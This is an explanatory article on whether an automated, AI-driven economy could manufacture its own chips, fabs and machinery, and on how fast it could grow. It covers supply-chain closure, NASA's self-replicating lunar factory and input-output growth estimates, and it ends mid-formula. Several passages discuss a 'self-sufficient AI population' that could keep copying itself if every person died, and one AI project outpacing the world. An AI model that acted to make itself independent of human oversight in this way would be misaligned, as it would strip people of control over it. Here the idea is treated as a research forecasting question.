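# Can an AI-driven economy reproduce its own chips, equipment and other physical inputs?

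## What it means for an AI economy to reproduce itself

An AI-driven economy is one in which AI systems, and the machines they control, do most of the work that people do now. Researchers disagree about how fast such an economy could grow, and much of the disagreement concerns its hardware. A trained AI model is a file that can be copied in minutes, and every copy is as capable as the original. But running more copies takes more chips, and making chips takes a factory equipped with machines made in other factories.

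Forethought, an Oxford institute that studies the effects of AI, draws the same contrast for robots in its research note *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). A developer that has just trained a powerful system can run millions of copies in parallel, but it would take years to produce millions of humanoid robots after the first perfect one. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours argues in *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* that the ultimate limit on speed is the shortest time in which anyone could build a whole production loop of solar panels, chip factories and robots.

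*Physical capital* means the durable things used in production, such as chips, machines, robots, factories and power plants. *Skilled AI labour* means the work that AI systems do. Its amount depends on how much computing hardware exists and how efficiently software uses it, so if better software halves the computation a task takes, the same chips can do twice the work without any new hardware. The *AI sector* means AI developers, data centres and the chip supply chain, treated as a single producer that trades with the rest of the economy.

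### The path of an AI chip

Engineers at a company such as Nvidia or Google spend a year or longer turning an AI chip's design into a detailed layout of circuits, which the company sends to a *fab*, a chip factory. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing hardware, reports in *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) that nearly all leading-edge AI chips come from the fabs of one company, TSMC, mainly in Taiwan. According to Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made*, the fab starts with wafers, discs of extremely pure silicon usually 300 mm across, and builds up the circuits layer by layer in hundreds of steps. A *lithography machine* repeatedly shines ultraviolet light through a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating, and chemicals then etch the pattern into the material below. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands,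 makes machines that use it; one such machine at an Intel plant weighs 165 tons. Three other firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make most of the *high-bandwidth memory*, stacks of fast memory chips that are the most expensive component of the finished product. *Advanced packaging* then joins processor and memory into one unit. For Nvidia's H100, TSMC uses a technique called CoWoS to set the processor alongside six memory stacks. After testing, the chips go into servers, and the servers go into data centres, which also need networking equipment, cooling, power delivery, a building and land. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* counts these costs separately from the chip.

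Some suppliers along this path also serve customers outside the AI sector, so the sector has no sharp boundary. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory by value in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic, the silicon for processors. Smartphone makers compete for the same leading-edge wafers. A leading-edge fab is therefore only partly in the AI sector, while a production line for high-bandwidth memory is almost entirely in it.

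### Reproduction and absorption

*Self-reproduction* is growth in which a sector or economy makes all the additional capital it needs from its own output. *Absorption* is growth in which a sector takes capacity, materials, money or workers from the rest of the economy.

A sector's growth usually comes partly from its own production and partly from outside suppliers, and the total does not show how much came from each. Suppose a sector starts the year with 100 units of capital and ends it with 190, after replacing whatever wore out. Its own factories made 30 of the additional units and outsiders supplied the other 60. The sector grew by 90%, but it could have grown by only 30% alone. To grow by 90% again the next year, it needs 171 more units. If its own factories again add 30% of the starting capital, they make 57, and outsiders have to supply the other 114, nearly double what they supplied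 before. If outsiders cannot supply that many, the sector's growth slows even though its own factories are adding capital at the same rate as before.

An AI economy can reproduce itself if its machines and factories can together make more of everything they consist of, even if no single robot, chip fab or robot plant can copy itself. Forethought thinks individual robots are unlikely to self-replicate and expects instead an array of machines, in a set of factories, each making parts for machines that make parts for other machines. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists what the array would have to do: extract materials, make parts, assemble robots, build factories and power plants, and produce more chips to train the AI that controls the robots.

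A sector can use some of its own product without reproducing itself. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models an AI sector that divides its output between firms that make final goods and its own operations, where AI replaces workers. This internal use keeps growth going after the final-goods firms have replaced all the labour they can. In the version of the model without it, growth levels off at that point. But the AI that the sector feeds back is a substitute for labour. A real AI sector could automate every job in its offices and fabs and still buy its steel and electrical transformers from other industries. The model, like any such loop, also needs ordinary labour to produce the first units of AI, because there is no AI output to feed back at the start.

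Self-reproduction also differs from recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up AI research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) replace that loose term with "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that AI systems are enough to speed up progress in AI capabilities without any growth in inputs from outside the loop, such as human labour and training compute. Neither condition implies the other. An economy that doubled its capital every two years for decades, entirely from its own output, would reproduce itself without accelerating. Software progress could accelerate for a while on a fixed stock of chips without any physical capital being reproduced.

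### Three questions that are often confused

One question is whether the sector can make all its inputs, which is separate from when it could do so or how fast. A sector that could make everything except lithography machines would still depend on whoever made those, however quickly it made the rest.

Another question is how fast an AI-driven economy could make its physical inputs, if it can make them at all. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, uses US government records of what each industry buys from the others to calculate that a fully automated economy using American production methods could double its output roughly every year. *Full automation* here means that machines can do every task in production that people now do. The calculation gives the growth rate possible with today's technology once the mix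 of factories suits growth, which is different from how fast the economy could grow starting from the factories that exist today. This distinction was central to a discussion beneath *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, the first instalment of Binder's technical series, where a reader who suspected that chip production would hold everything up was thinking largely of growth from existing factories.

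The rise in computing power is the usual evidence on whether the AI sector has so far grown by reproducing itself, but it cannot settle the question. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. The sector could have achieved this by building its own new fabs or by outbidding phone makers for production at existing ones. The figure also rises when each chip improves, even if the number of chips does not.

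Answering one of these questions helps only a little in answering the others. A young sector that absorbs resources from a much larger economy can grow faster than it could ever reproduce itself, so its rapid growth in the past is weak evidence that it would grow rapidly if it had to produce its own inputs. And if the AI sector has never made its own machine tools, a later one with capable robots might still be able to.

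### Growth rates, yearly multiples and doubling times

Writers on the subject express the speed of growth as a continuous yearly rate *g*, a yearly multiple *m* or a doubling time. A quantity growing at rate *g* multiplies by *e* to the power *gt* in *t* years, so *m* is *e* to the power *g*, and *g* is the natural logarithm of *m*. The doubling time in years is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693, divided by *g*.

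The annual multiple of 2.5 for new computing capacity corresponds to a doubling time of about 0.75 years, or 9 months (0.693 divided by 0.92, the approximate natural logarithm of 2.5). The table adds two more cases. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* gives a growth rate of 0.59 per year for a fully automated economy that reinvests everything, allowing for construction delays and worsening ore. 80,000 Hours reports growth of 30% a year from an Epoch AI model of an economy in which a general-purpose robot costs less than $10,000.

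| What grows | Growth rate *g* (per year) | Yearly multiple | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI computing capacity added each quarter | 0.92 | 2.5 | 9 months |
| Output of a fully automated economy | 0.59 | 1.8 | 14 months |
| Output of an economy with cheap general-purpose robots | 0.26 | 1.3 | 2.6 years |

A quantity growing at a rate of 0.92 per year multiplies by about 2.5 in a year, an increase of about 150% rather than 92%, because the growth compounds continuously. At low rates, the rate and the annual increase are nearly equal. For example, an economy growing at 0.02 per year grows by 2.02%.

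The rows also measure different things, so the table does not show that the AI sector already outpaces a self-reproducing economy. The figure for computing capacity measures the computing power that chip designers sell in a quarter. The installed stock would settle at the same growth rate only after sales had grown steadily for some time. Better chips also supply more computing power from much the same factory. The other two rows describe the output of whole economies, and the 0.59 holds only if production methods stay the same.

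### Where "outside" begins

An AI economy reproduces itself if it doesn't need a growing amount of help from outside. Whether an economy qualifies depends on what counts as outside, which can be the rest of the economy, other countries, or nature.

The narrowest boundary is drawn around a single data-centre company. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the same feedback loop can describe a country, with gross domestic product as its output, or an AI firm, with revenue as its output. Better AI brings the firm more revenue, the revenue buys more chips, and the chips make for better AI. They think this loop is clearly operating already. However, the loop is financial. The firm can buy chips without making any, and it can do so on good terms only while its purchases are too small to move prices much, as Cunningham and colleagues assume. Some large customers have moved closer to production.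 They have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix memory lines and the EUV machines to equip them, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*. Within the customer's own boundary, this is still absorption, since other firms do the building. A boundary around the whole AI sector would include the memory lines and the EUV machines but not the concrete and the electricity.

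A country can use foreign trade to get the inputs it doesn't make. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power produced since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China itself makes. The United States therefore has most of the world's AI hardware but not the fabs that made most of it, and its stock could not have grown as it did on domestic production alone. China is closer to a test of national self-reproduction, though not by choice, because US export controls restricted Huawei's access to TSMC. Huawei now has its Ascend chips made through a separate manufacturing chain.

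Models of national growth have to make an assumption about trade. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* leaves trade out of its equations. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, which follows the American economy from its present state, holds net exports fixed and requires all production above today's level to come from domestic capacity. Both choices rightly rule out growth that relies on borrowed foreign capacity. But they also assume that American industry could learn to make what it now imports, which is a large assumption for a product with a single supplier abroad.

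In one sense, the world economy already reproduces itself, since it has no outside suppliers and has produced every existing fab and lithography machine. But it cannot manufacture workers. Binder treats this as the constraint on all physical production to date, because extra factories are of little use without people to staff them. Full automation would remove the constraint, because the workers would be robots and computer chips, which can be manufactured like other capital goods. Whether the world economy can make all its inputs therefore depends mostly on how much work machines can do.

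The world economy as a whole imports nothing, but the AI sector within it can still draw resources from other industries. In 2025, the sector's demand for memory raised prices for the makers of phones, cars and games consoles, as Epoch AI describes. This was a way for the sector to grow, but for the world as a whole it only moved existing memory capacity from one use to another.

No economy makes copper atoms or sunlight, so wherever the boundary is drawn, self-reproduction can only mean that an economy makes all the equipment it needs to extract and process these natural inputs. On this basis, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* treats depletion as an increase in the machinery the economy must build before it can double, because each ton of metal takes more mining machinery as deposits get worse.

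## How much of its own supply chain the economy must contain

*Closure* is the degree to which a productive system can make the parts and materials it needs. A system with full closure can copy itself from ore, sunlight and its own output, while one with partial closure has to import what it cannot make. Nearly full closure is much easier to reach than full closure, so it matters how much a small gap slows growth.

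The term "closure" comes from engineers who designed factories to copy themselves on the Moon. *Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), a chapter of a NASA report, proposes a test that involves taking the factory and all its machines apart and checking whether the factory could have made every piece. It must also make enough of each piece, fast enough. A factory that can build motors, but only half as many as its machines contain, fails the test. The chapter applies the same idea to energy and control. If people on Earth have to direct the machines, the factory lacks closure in information even if it makes all its own parts.

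A figure such as "95% closure" can mean that an economy makes 95% of its inputs by mass, by value or by number of kinds of part. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) lists 7.7 tons of equipment for starting an industry on the Moon, including about 0.4 tons of electronics. An industry that could make everything on the list except the electronics would have about 95% closure by mass. Its closure by value would be lower, because electronics cost far more per kilogram than metal frames. And because nearly every machine on the list contains electronics, the industry could not finish an excavator, printer or robot without importing some.

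Which measure matters depends on what makes importing difficult. Mass matters for a lunar factory, because every imported kilogram must be launched on a rocket. Value matters for a factory that trades, because it has to pay for its imports with exports. If outsiders refuse to sell, the kind of part matters, because one missing component can stop production of everything that contains it, however little it weighs or costs.

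### Why 99% is not enough

Suppose a 100-ton factory doubles every year and imports 1% of the mass it adds. The first doubling takes 1 ton of imports. After ten doublings the factory weighs 102,400 tons, and the next doubling takes 1,024 tons of imports. The imported share is still 1%, but the factory needs about 1,000 times as much from outside.

If outsiders can send only 1 ton a year, the factory can add only 100 tons a year, whatever its own capacity. After ten years it weighs 1,100 tons instead of 102,400. In general, if imports make up a share *v* of new capital and outsiders supply a fixed amount *M* each year, the system grows at most linearly, by *M*/*v* a year. This growth eventually stops because machines wear out. If every machine lasts 20 years, the factory levels off at 2,000 tons, because replacing worn-out machines then uses up all the imports.

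Reducing the imported share only delays the point at which imports limit growth. Going from 1% to 0.1% lets the same imports support ten times as much new capital, but a system that keeps doubling grows tenfold in 3.3 doublings. *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (2023) proposes robots that build copies of themselves from asteroid rock, with 1% to 5% of the material coming from Earth. A single space probe would carry enough Earth material for 3,000 robots, and the paper counts the system as 100% closed until that supply runs out. If the population started from one robot and kept doubling, the supply would run out during the twelfth doubling.

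Trade can supply the missing part for as long as the supplier also expands. Suppose the supplier can at first provide 1,000 times what the factory needs and doubles its output every ten years. If the factory doubles every year, it outgrows this supply after about 11 years, compared with about 10 if the supplier did not grow at all. From then on, the factory's growth slows towards the supplier's rate, so a large supplier delays the limit on a fast-growing customer but does not remove it.

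*Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh Podcast June 2023* applies this to AI. Growth can feed itself to the extent that computing power is the input further growth needs, but any other necessary input eventually becomes a bottleneck. An AI economy might send robots and AI workers to its suppliers so that the suppliers could grow at the same pace. Those suppliers would then be physically part of the self-reproducing system, whoever owned them.

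### NASA's lunar factory

The NASA chapter came out of a ten-week summer study in 1980. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), the study's leaders had informally decided to avoid full self-replication as too controversial, but NASA's head, Robert Frosch, insisted that someone look at it. Four participants, including Freitas, then formed their own team. One of their designs was a 100-ton "seed" factory that would mine lunar soil, extract the useful elements, make parts and assemble them into more factory. The team aimed for a factory that could produce its own mass in a year.

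The team thought full closure was achievable in principle but suspected that partial closure made more sense in the near term. Its report cites earlier studies of space manufacturing that found closure of 90% to 96% attainable, but those studies concerned factories that make other products, not factories that copy themselves. Metzger (2016), in *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity*, puts the 1980 design at only 80%, meaning that a fifth of the mass of each new factory would come from Earth. Engineers call the imported parts "vitamin parts", after the vitamin C that people need but cannot make. They are typically light and hard to manufacture, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

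The team calculated how many kilograms of lunar soil a factory must process to obtain every element in one kilogram of its product. The mix of 84 elements that American industry used in the 1970s required almost 3,000 kg, while the team's own 18-element design required 45 kg. But all the mixes it examined passed 90% closure at between 2 and 14 kg. Most of the soil was needed for the small amounts of rare elements that make up the last few per cent, so a design that does without them needs far less soil. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) likewise concludes that closure favours simple designs over sophisticated ones.

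The team did not show that the factory could make all its own parts. An appendix, *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, estimates that the seed would contain about a million parts of perhaps a thousand kinds, and that a complete check would probably take tens of thousands of hours of work even for a very simple system. The team argued instead that four processes (plaster casting, vapour deposition, extrusion and laser machining) could make the common mechanical parts of most machines, such as bolts, shafts and springs. The argument is reasonable for such parts, but it does not cover microelectronics, which the appendix leaves to other work, allowing 7 tons for the equipment to make them. Chips were far simpler in 1980, but an AI economy needs modern ones, and a single EUV lithography machine used to make those can weigh more than the entire lunar seed.

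Electronics are the hard part because the equipment is so heavy compared with its product. Freitas and Merkle quote the engineer George Friedman's observation that it takes many tons of machinery to produce a few ounces of microchips. They put the ratio at roughly 35,000 to 1. It makes little sense for a small factory in space to copy that machinery when a rocket can bring the chips. A large economy can spread the same machinery over far more chips, so making all its own parts gets easier as the system grows. The NASA team did not know how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be.

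Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, begun in 1918, is an early example of how much of a supply chain one owner could control. According to Freitas and Merkle, Ford supplied it with ore, coal, timber and rubber from its own mines, forests and plantations, and made its own steel, glass, tyres and engines there, which gave it nearly complete closure in making cars. To reproduce itself, however, the Rouge would also have had to make its own presses, furnaces and machine tools.

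### Later plans for industry in space

Metzger and colleagues revisited the problem and proposed sending starter equipment that cannot copy itself, rather than a complete factory. This equipment builds a second generation that is cruder and heavier than the first, and later generations recover the lost sophistication. The third generation makes 90% of its electronics on the Moon, the fourth 95%, the fifth 99% and the sixth all of them. The plan aims for 100% because, in the model, if the Moon never makes its own chips, the mass of chips that rockets must carry grows exponentially and becomes too expensive to launch within a few decades.

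In the model by Metzger and colleagues, landing 12 tons of equipment over about 20 years leads to 156 tons of lunar industry, and landing 41 tons, with faster manufacturing, leads to as much as 40,000 tons. They also drop the requirement that every site be able to copy itself. One laboratory could house the lithography machines and send chips to the rest of the Moon, much as a few fabs serve the whole Earth. However, the model is a spreadsheet that balances mass, energy and production time. It assumes that robots will build lithography machines as easily as people do after a couple more decades of progress, which is the point in dispute for an AI economy.

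Other designs avoid making chips. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020) describes a spacecraft of under 100 kg that could copy roughly 70% of its own mass. It would carry its computers, sensors, solar cells and optical parts from Earth and stop reproducing when they ran out. The asteroid proposal keeps its imports low partly by using mechanical devices for many jobs. These devices are built with 18th- and 19th-century methods and need less precise parts than electronics do. Neither approach would help an AI economy much. A lunar digger can work with a crude controller, but an AI economy relies on chips for its labour, so a shortage of them would limit how much work it could do.

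### Hanson's case against local self-sufficiency

The economist Robin Hanson (1999), in *Dreams of Autarky*, argues that futurists habitually overestimate how well a small part of the economy could do without the rest. His examples include space colonies, nanotechnology that can make anything on request, and a "local singularity", in which one project pulls far ahead of the world. Hanson replies that people became rich through a worldwide division of labour and are unlikely to give it up soon. He suspects that futurists make this mistake because they don't notice how dependent people have become on one another. A living cell makes most of what it needs and small tribes were fairly self-reliant, but modern producers rely heavily on others. As further evidence, he notes that people readily restrict trade, apparently without realising how much of their wealth comes from it.

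Hanson reposted parts of the essay in November 2008, during a long debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky about whether one AI project could suddenly overtake everyone else. In the book of the debate, Hanson's essay comes directly after Yudkowsky's *Total Nano Domination*. Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to improve its own design could become so capable within a single project that it would need little from outsiders. It could do their intellectual work itself, and it might invent manufacturing methods that require few bought-in parts. *Seq Rerun Dreams of Autarky*, a later LessWrong discussion page for the essay, includes a related reply that an AI working much faster than people would find it easier to copy itself than to bring its human partners up to speed.

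Copying AIs weakens the part of Hanson's argument that concerns labour. People specialise partly because each can learn only a few trades in a lifetime, whereas an AI developer can make as many copies of a trained specialist as its chips can run. But the division of labour also involves specialised equipment, which cannot be copied like software. To avoid this limit, an AI would need something like molecular manufacturing, which would build objects atom by atom. Freitas and Merkle calculate that a proposed molecular arm of about 4 million atoms could assemble its own mass in roughly 4 seconds. Such a device would largely remove the difficulty with chipmaking equipment, but it exists only as a design, so it cannot support an argument about today's fabs.

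Hanson's argument is strongest when applied to a small part of the economy, such as one company or one data-centre complex. It is much weaker when applied to a world economy that automates while its parts keep trading with one another, because that economy keeps its division of labour. He was also predicting what people would choose, and a government or an AI with a strong reason to be independent might accept the cost.

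### Dependencies and substitutes

The difficulty Hanson describes can be drawn as a network that links each product to its inputs. Making an AI chip requires a lithography machine, which requires lasers and mirrors, which require instruments to make them. All of this equipment contains chips, so the links form a loop. An economy that already has every product can keep the loop going, but if it lacks even one, it may be unable to make anything that depends on it, directly or indirectly.

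Whether the list of products ends depends on how many new kinds each one requires. The NASA chapter considers a factory whose designers keep adding machines to make the parts it lacks. If each kind of part requires, on average, one or more new kinds, the list never ends. If it requires fewer than one, the list is finite but can be long. For example, starting with 1,000 kinds and adding 0.9 new kinds for each gives a total of 10,000. The world economy makes its own equipment, so its list must be finite, but that alone doesn't show how much of the list a smaller economy could leave out.

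The main reply is that automated producers can find ways to manage without a missing supplier. Once machines make most goods cheaply, the inputs that still need scarce workers or foreign suppliers become relatively expensive, so producers have a strong reason to automate those inputs or redesign their products to use less of them. A robot with hydraulic joints, for example, can use small motors to control large forces, so it needs fewer heavy motors and less power electronics than one with electric joints.

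Substitution works well where engineers already know another way to do the job. It works less well for EUV lithography, where there is no second design to buy. The NASA team also warned that each machine added to fill a gap may open new ones. Developing a substitute therefore takes an uncertain amount of time, and an economy that doubles every year may use up its stock of the missing part before the substitute is ready.

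### When people are the missing input

Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, applies the idea of closure to human labour. In an early 2026 post she defines a "self-sufficient AI population" as AI systems, together with their chips, power plants, robots and factories, that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every person suddenly died. Robots would already have to be in place throughout the supply chain, even if AI were capable of all the work. If people still ran the power stations, the AI systems might lose power before they could build robots to take over. Cotra thinks such a population could exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten.

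In the debate *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree by decades about when AI could do without people. Lee, a journalist who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots, gives it less than a 10% chance of happening within 20 years, with a median of 50 years, and thinks it may never happen. He expects specialised machines to do 95% to 99% of most jobs and people to do the rest, because a person who loads parts or repairs a machine is cheaper than a robot that can do everything.

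Needing a person for 1% of working hours matters more than importing 1% of parts. A machine needs imported parts once, when it is built, but it needs an operator for as long as it runs. If the number of people is fixed, the economy can grow only until all of them are fully occupied with this work, unless better robots reduce the human share further.

The two also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks it could take decades to restart the world's fabs if all their employees vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind. He points out that thousands of people in Taiwan each know the settings that keep a particular machine working. Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI on such jobs because automating them is profitable, and that more capable systems could work out the rest by trial and error. Her first answer is convincing for chipmaking,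 where output is so valuable. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, asks about the thousands of obscure components further up the chain, where the incentive to automate is weaker. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to handle them, so her forecast depends heavily on robots that can take on unfamiliar work without special training.

Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on the labour of tens of millions of people. She would like someone to map the whole supply chain and track how that number falls. This would be the kind of closure analysis that the NASA team found too laborious for a 100-ton factory, applied to a vastly larger system.

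### National self-sufficiency in chips

Governments that want to make their own chips face a version of the same problem, and in their case the cost has been estimated. *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* (2021), by the consulting firm BCG and the American chip industry's trade association, SIA, estimates what it would have taken for each region to have a complete supply chain for the chips it consumed in 2019. This would have required an additional $0.9 trillion to $1.2 trillion of upfront investment and $45 billion to $125 billion more each year, and would have raised chip prices by 35% to 65%. BCG has since repeated the figure of roughly $1 trillion, but it comes from the same estimate.

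Tom's Hardware's *Industry study details semiconductor industry globalization problem* quotes the report's warning that the yearly cost would nearly wipe out the industry's profits, which were $126 billion in 2019. That is true only at the top of the estimated range, since the cost at the bottom is a little over a third of profits. The trade association represents companies that gain from open trade, so it had an interest in a high number. Even taken at face value, the estimate implies that duplication would be very expensive but affordable for large economies. However, it covers several regional chains at a fixed level of consumption, while a self-reproducing economy would have to keep expanding its chain.

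China has the strongest reason to build its own chip supply chain, because US export controls limit what it can buy. BCG's *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain* describes China as already a leader in assembling, packaging and testing chips, which takes less skill and capital than the other stages, and as investing heavily in the rest. In its coverage of the study, Tom's Hardware listed China's first DDR4 memory, its first domestic solid-state drives, its first 7-nanometre data-centre processor and progress on a chipmaking tool. It is easy to read too much into such announcements, because a processor designed in China may still be made in a foreign fab.

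Huawei's Ascend chips are better evidence, since Huawei no longer relies on TSMC to make them. But by Epoch AI's figures, China's own production accounts for less than a tenth of the AI computing power made worldwide since 2022. An entirely Chinese supply chain would also lack ASML's EUV machines, so it would have to print its finest patterns by other means until China develops EUV machines of its own. China has greatly expanded the range of products it can make, but a fab built with foreign tools still needs foreign suppliers to get more of those tools.

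## How fast an automated economy could copy its own capital

An economy that can make everything it needs can grow using its own output. How fast it can grow depends on how much capital is needed to make each good, including the capital needed to make its materials and parts. Economists can calculate the economy's maximum growth rate from a full list of these requirements.

### From one good to many

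Suppose an economy produces only one good, a machine that makes more machines. Each machine makes *A* machines a year, the economy reinvests a share *s* of its output, and a share *d* of the machines wears out each year. The stock of machines then grows at the rate

*g* = *sA* − *d*.

Trammell and Korinek (2023) use this equation in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* to review what economic theory implies about full automation. If each machine makes one machine a year, 10% of machines wear out each year and the economy reinvests everything, *g* is 0.9 and the stock doubles in about nine months. If people consume half the output, *g* falls by more than half, to 0.4, because 10% of machines still wear out each year.

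In most growth models, each additional machine adds less output than the one before because the number of workers to run them is limited. When machines do all the work, twice as many machines make twice as much, and growth continues at the same rate. If better technology also raised output per machine (*A*), growth would speed up. Trammell and Korinek give the example of robots that double their numbers in one year and triple them in the next.

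Making machines also takes materials, which themselves take machines to make. Suppose one machine can make either one new machine a year, using up 0.5 units of steel, or two units of steel a year. An economy with 100 machines then grows fastest with 80 of them making machines and 20 making steel. The 20 steelmaking machines produce 40 units of steel a year, just enough for the other 80 to make 80 new machines. The economy adds machines at a rate of 80 a year for every 100 it has, so *g* is 0.8. If 10% of the machines wear out each year, 10 of the 80 new ones are replacements, and *g* is 0.7.

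A machine must run for a year to make another machine and for a further quarter of a year to make the steel in it, so its payback time is 1.25 years. Without depreciation, the fastest growth rate is one divided by the payback time, or 0.8 per year. It would be 1 per year if making the steel took no machine time. The economy also needs the right mix of machines to grow this fast. With 50 machines in each industry, it could make only 50 machines a year at first, and three quarters of its steelmaking capacity would be idle.

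With hundreds of goods, the same bookkeeping takes matrices, or tables of numbers. Let *x* list how much each sector produces in a year. Let *U* hold the inputs each sector uses up per unit of output, *B* the capital it needs in place, and *D* the capital it must replace each year. If the economy reinvests everything, does not trade and grows at the same rate in every sector, then

*x* = *Ux* + *Dx* + *gBx*.

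The left side is total output, and the right side divides it into inputs, replacements and new capital. Solving for *g* is an eigenvalue problem. By the Perron–Frobenius theorem, exactly one solution has positive output in every sector. Its *g* is the *Von Neumann growth rate*, the fastest steady rate at which an economy with given production methods can grow if it reinvests all its output. Its *x* is the mix of sectors that achieves this rate. In the example with depreciation, *g* is 0.7 and the economy makes two machines for every unit of steel.

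The name comes from the mathematician John von Neumann, who first published the method for finding this rate in German in the late 1930s, with an English translation following in 1945. The data come from a tradition that the economist Wassily Leontief began in the 1930s with *input-output tables*, which list what each industry buys from every other. Binder recounts that in 1945 Leontief used his tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used Leontief's method to study how fast industry could prepare for another war.

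Modern tables are in dollars. If the price of steel doubled, the entries for steel would change, but *g* would stay the same because factories would need as many tons as before. This holds only if each entry covers one kind of good at one price.

### Binder's estimate for the United States

Binder, who posts on the forum LessWrong as djbinder, applies von Neumann's method to the American economy in the series *The AI Industrial Explosion*. He starts with government tables for 2017 that divide the economy into 398 sectors, then adds data on each sector's equipment and buildings and how fast they wear out. He also includes roads, water systems and public power utilities, which raise the capital stock from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion. The capital data divide the economy into only about 70 industries, so Binder gives every sector within an industry the same capital per dollar of output.

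The result depends heavily on how many hours the equipment runs, since a factory that runs twice as long needs half as much capital per unit of output. Binder compares four levels of operation. *Current* is how plants actually operate, and *full production* is what they could make within their existing shifts. *Emergency* is what manufacturers tell the Census Bureau they could make by working around the clock, as in a war, with realistic pauses for maintenance. The fourth level is a theoretical maximum, with every plant running all 168 hours of the week. Binder thinks a robot economy would fall between the last two.

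The table gives growth rates per year, and each row keeps the changes made in the rows above it.

| What the calculation includes | Current | Full production | Emergency | 168 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing in place of wages | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Mines and wells that need twice the capital | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
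| Build lags | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Consumption by households | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

An economy with free labour at current running hours would grow at 0.61 per year, and one that pays for robots and computing but runs around the clock would grow at 0.79. The increase comes entirely from the longer hours, since paying for robots and computing lowers growth for the same running hours. Binder assumes that longer hours do not wear machines out sooner. If wear rose in proportion to output, growth at the emergency level would be only about 0.025 per year lower.

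With lags included, the automated economy's capital would grow at a continuous rate of 0.59 per year under emergency running and 0.95 at the theoretical maximum, doubling in 14 and 9 months respectively. After consumption, the rates would fall to 0.32 and 0.57, and doubling would take 26 and 15 months.

### Robots and computing in place of wages

Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 when mass-produced like a car. A robot working nearly all the time at $30 an hour would do about $260,000 worth of work a year, so it would earn back its price in about six weeks.

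He bases the computing requirement on Joseph Carlsmith's (2020) estimate that 10^15 operations a second are plausibly enough to match a human brain. A server with eight AI chips, which costs about $425,000 including its share of the data centre, performs about 30 times as many. It can run all year, while an employee works about 2,000 hours. On these figures, one server replaces about 130 workers.

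The costs of robots and computing have little effect on growth because other capital takes longer to reproduce. A robot that earns back its price in six weeks needs longer than that to copy itself, since the copy also requires steel, electricity and a factory, and the capital that provides those takes much longer to pay for itself. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much, the growth rate at emergency running would fall only from 0.79 to 0.46.

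The tenfold test does not cover all the uncertainty about computing. Carlsmith's plausible range spans four orders of magnitude, so the true requirement could be around a hundred times Binder's figure. At the prices Binder uses, a server rents for about $140,000 a year and replaces workers paid $9.1 million, so computing costs about 1.5% of their wages. If the requirement were a hundred times higher, computing would cost more than the workers. Binder, commenting as djbinder, accepts that a thousandfold increase could slow growth a great deal, but he expects the slowdown to be temporary because the cost of running AI keeps falling. His reply is reasonable, but it relies on progress that the calculation otherwise leaves out.

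### What a fast-growing economy would produce

The American economy has far too little heavy industry to grow at the maximum rate. Machinery would have to rise from 1.1% of output to 17.1%, construction from 4.7% to 19.5%, primary metals from 0.6% to 6.7%, and electronics from 1.1% to 6.4%. Robot manufacturing would account for only 1.4% of output and data centres for 0.5%. Binder warns against taking these shares literally, since prices would change greatly as the economy was rebuilt. But the 0.59 figure still applies to an economy very different from today's, and getting there would take several years.

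To check whether the United States is unusual, Binder repeats the free-labour calculation for 18 industrial countries at current running hours. He excludes Ireland, where profit shifting by multinationals inflates measured output, and the United Kingdom, whose capital data look wrong. The other rates range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France and average 0.54, the same as the American figure on this measure. The international data have only 45 sectors, which makes the American rate about 11% lower than in the detailed tables.

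China is missing because Binder could not find reliable data. He expects its rate to be somewhat higher, since Chinese industry uses more labour and less capital.

### How much people would consume

To copy its capital at the maximum rate, an economy would have to reinvest everything beyond what it needs to keep running, which no society does. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. With robots to staff new factories, the return on investment would be much higher, giving people more reason to save.

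To estimate how much they would save, Binder uses a standard model named after the economist Frank Ramsey. The best growth rate in this model is

*g* = (*r* − *ρ*)/*η*,

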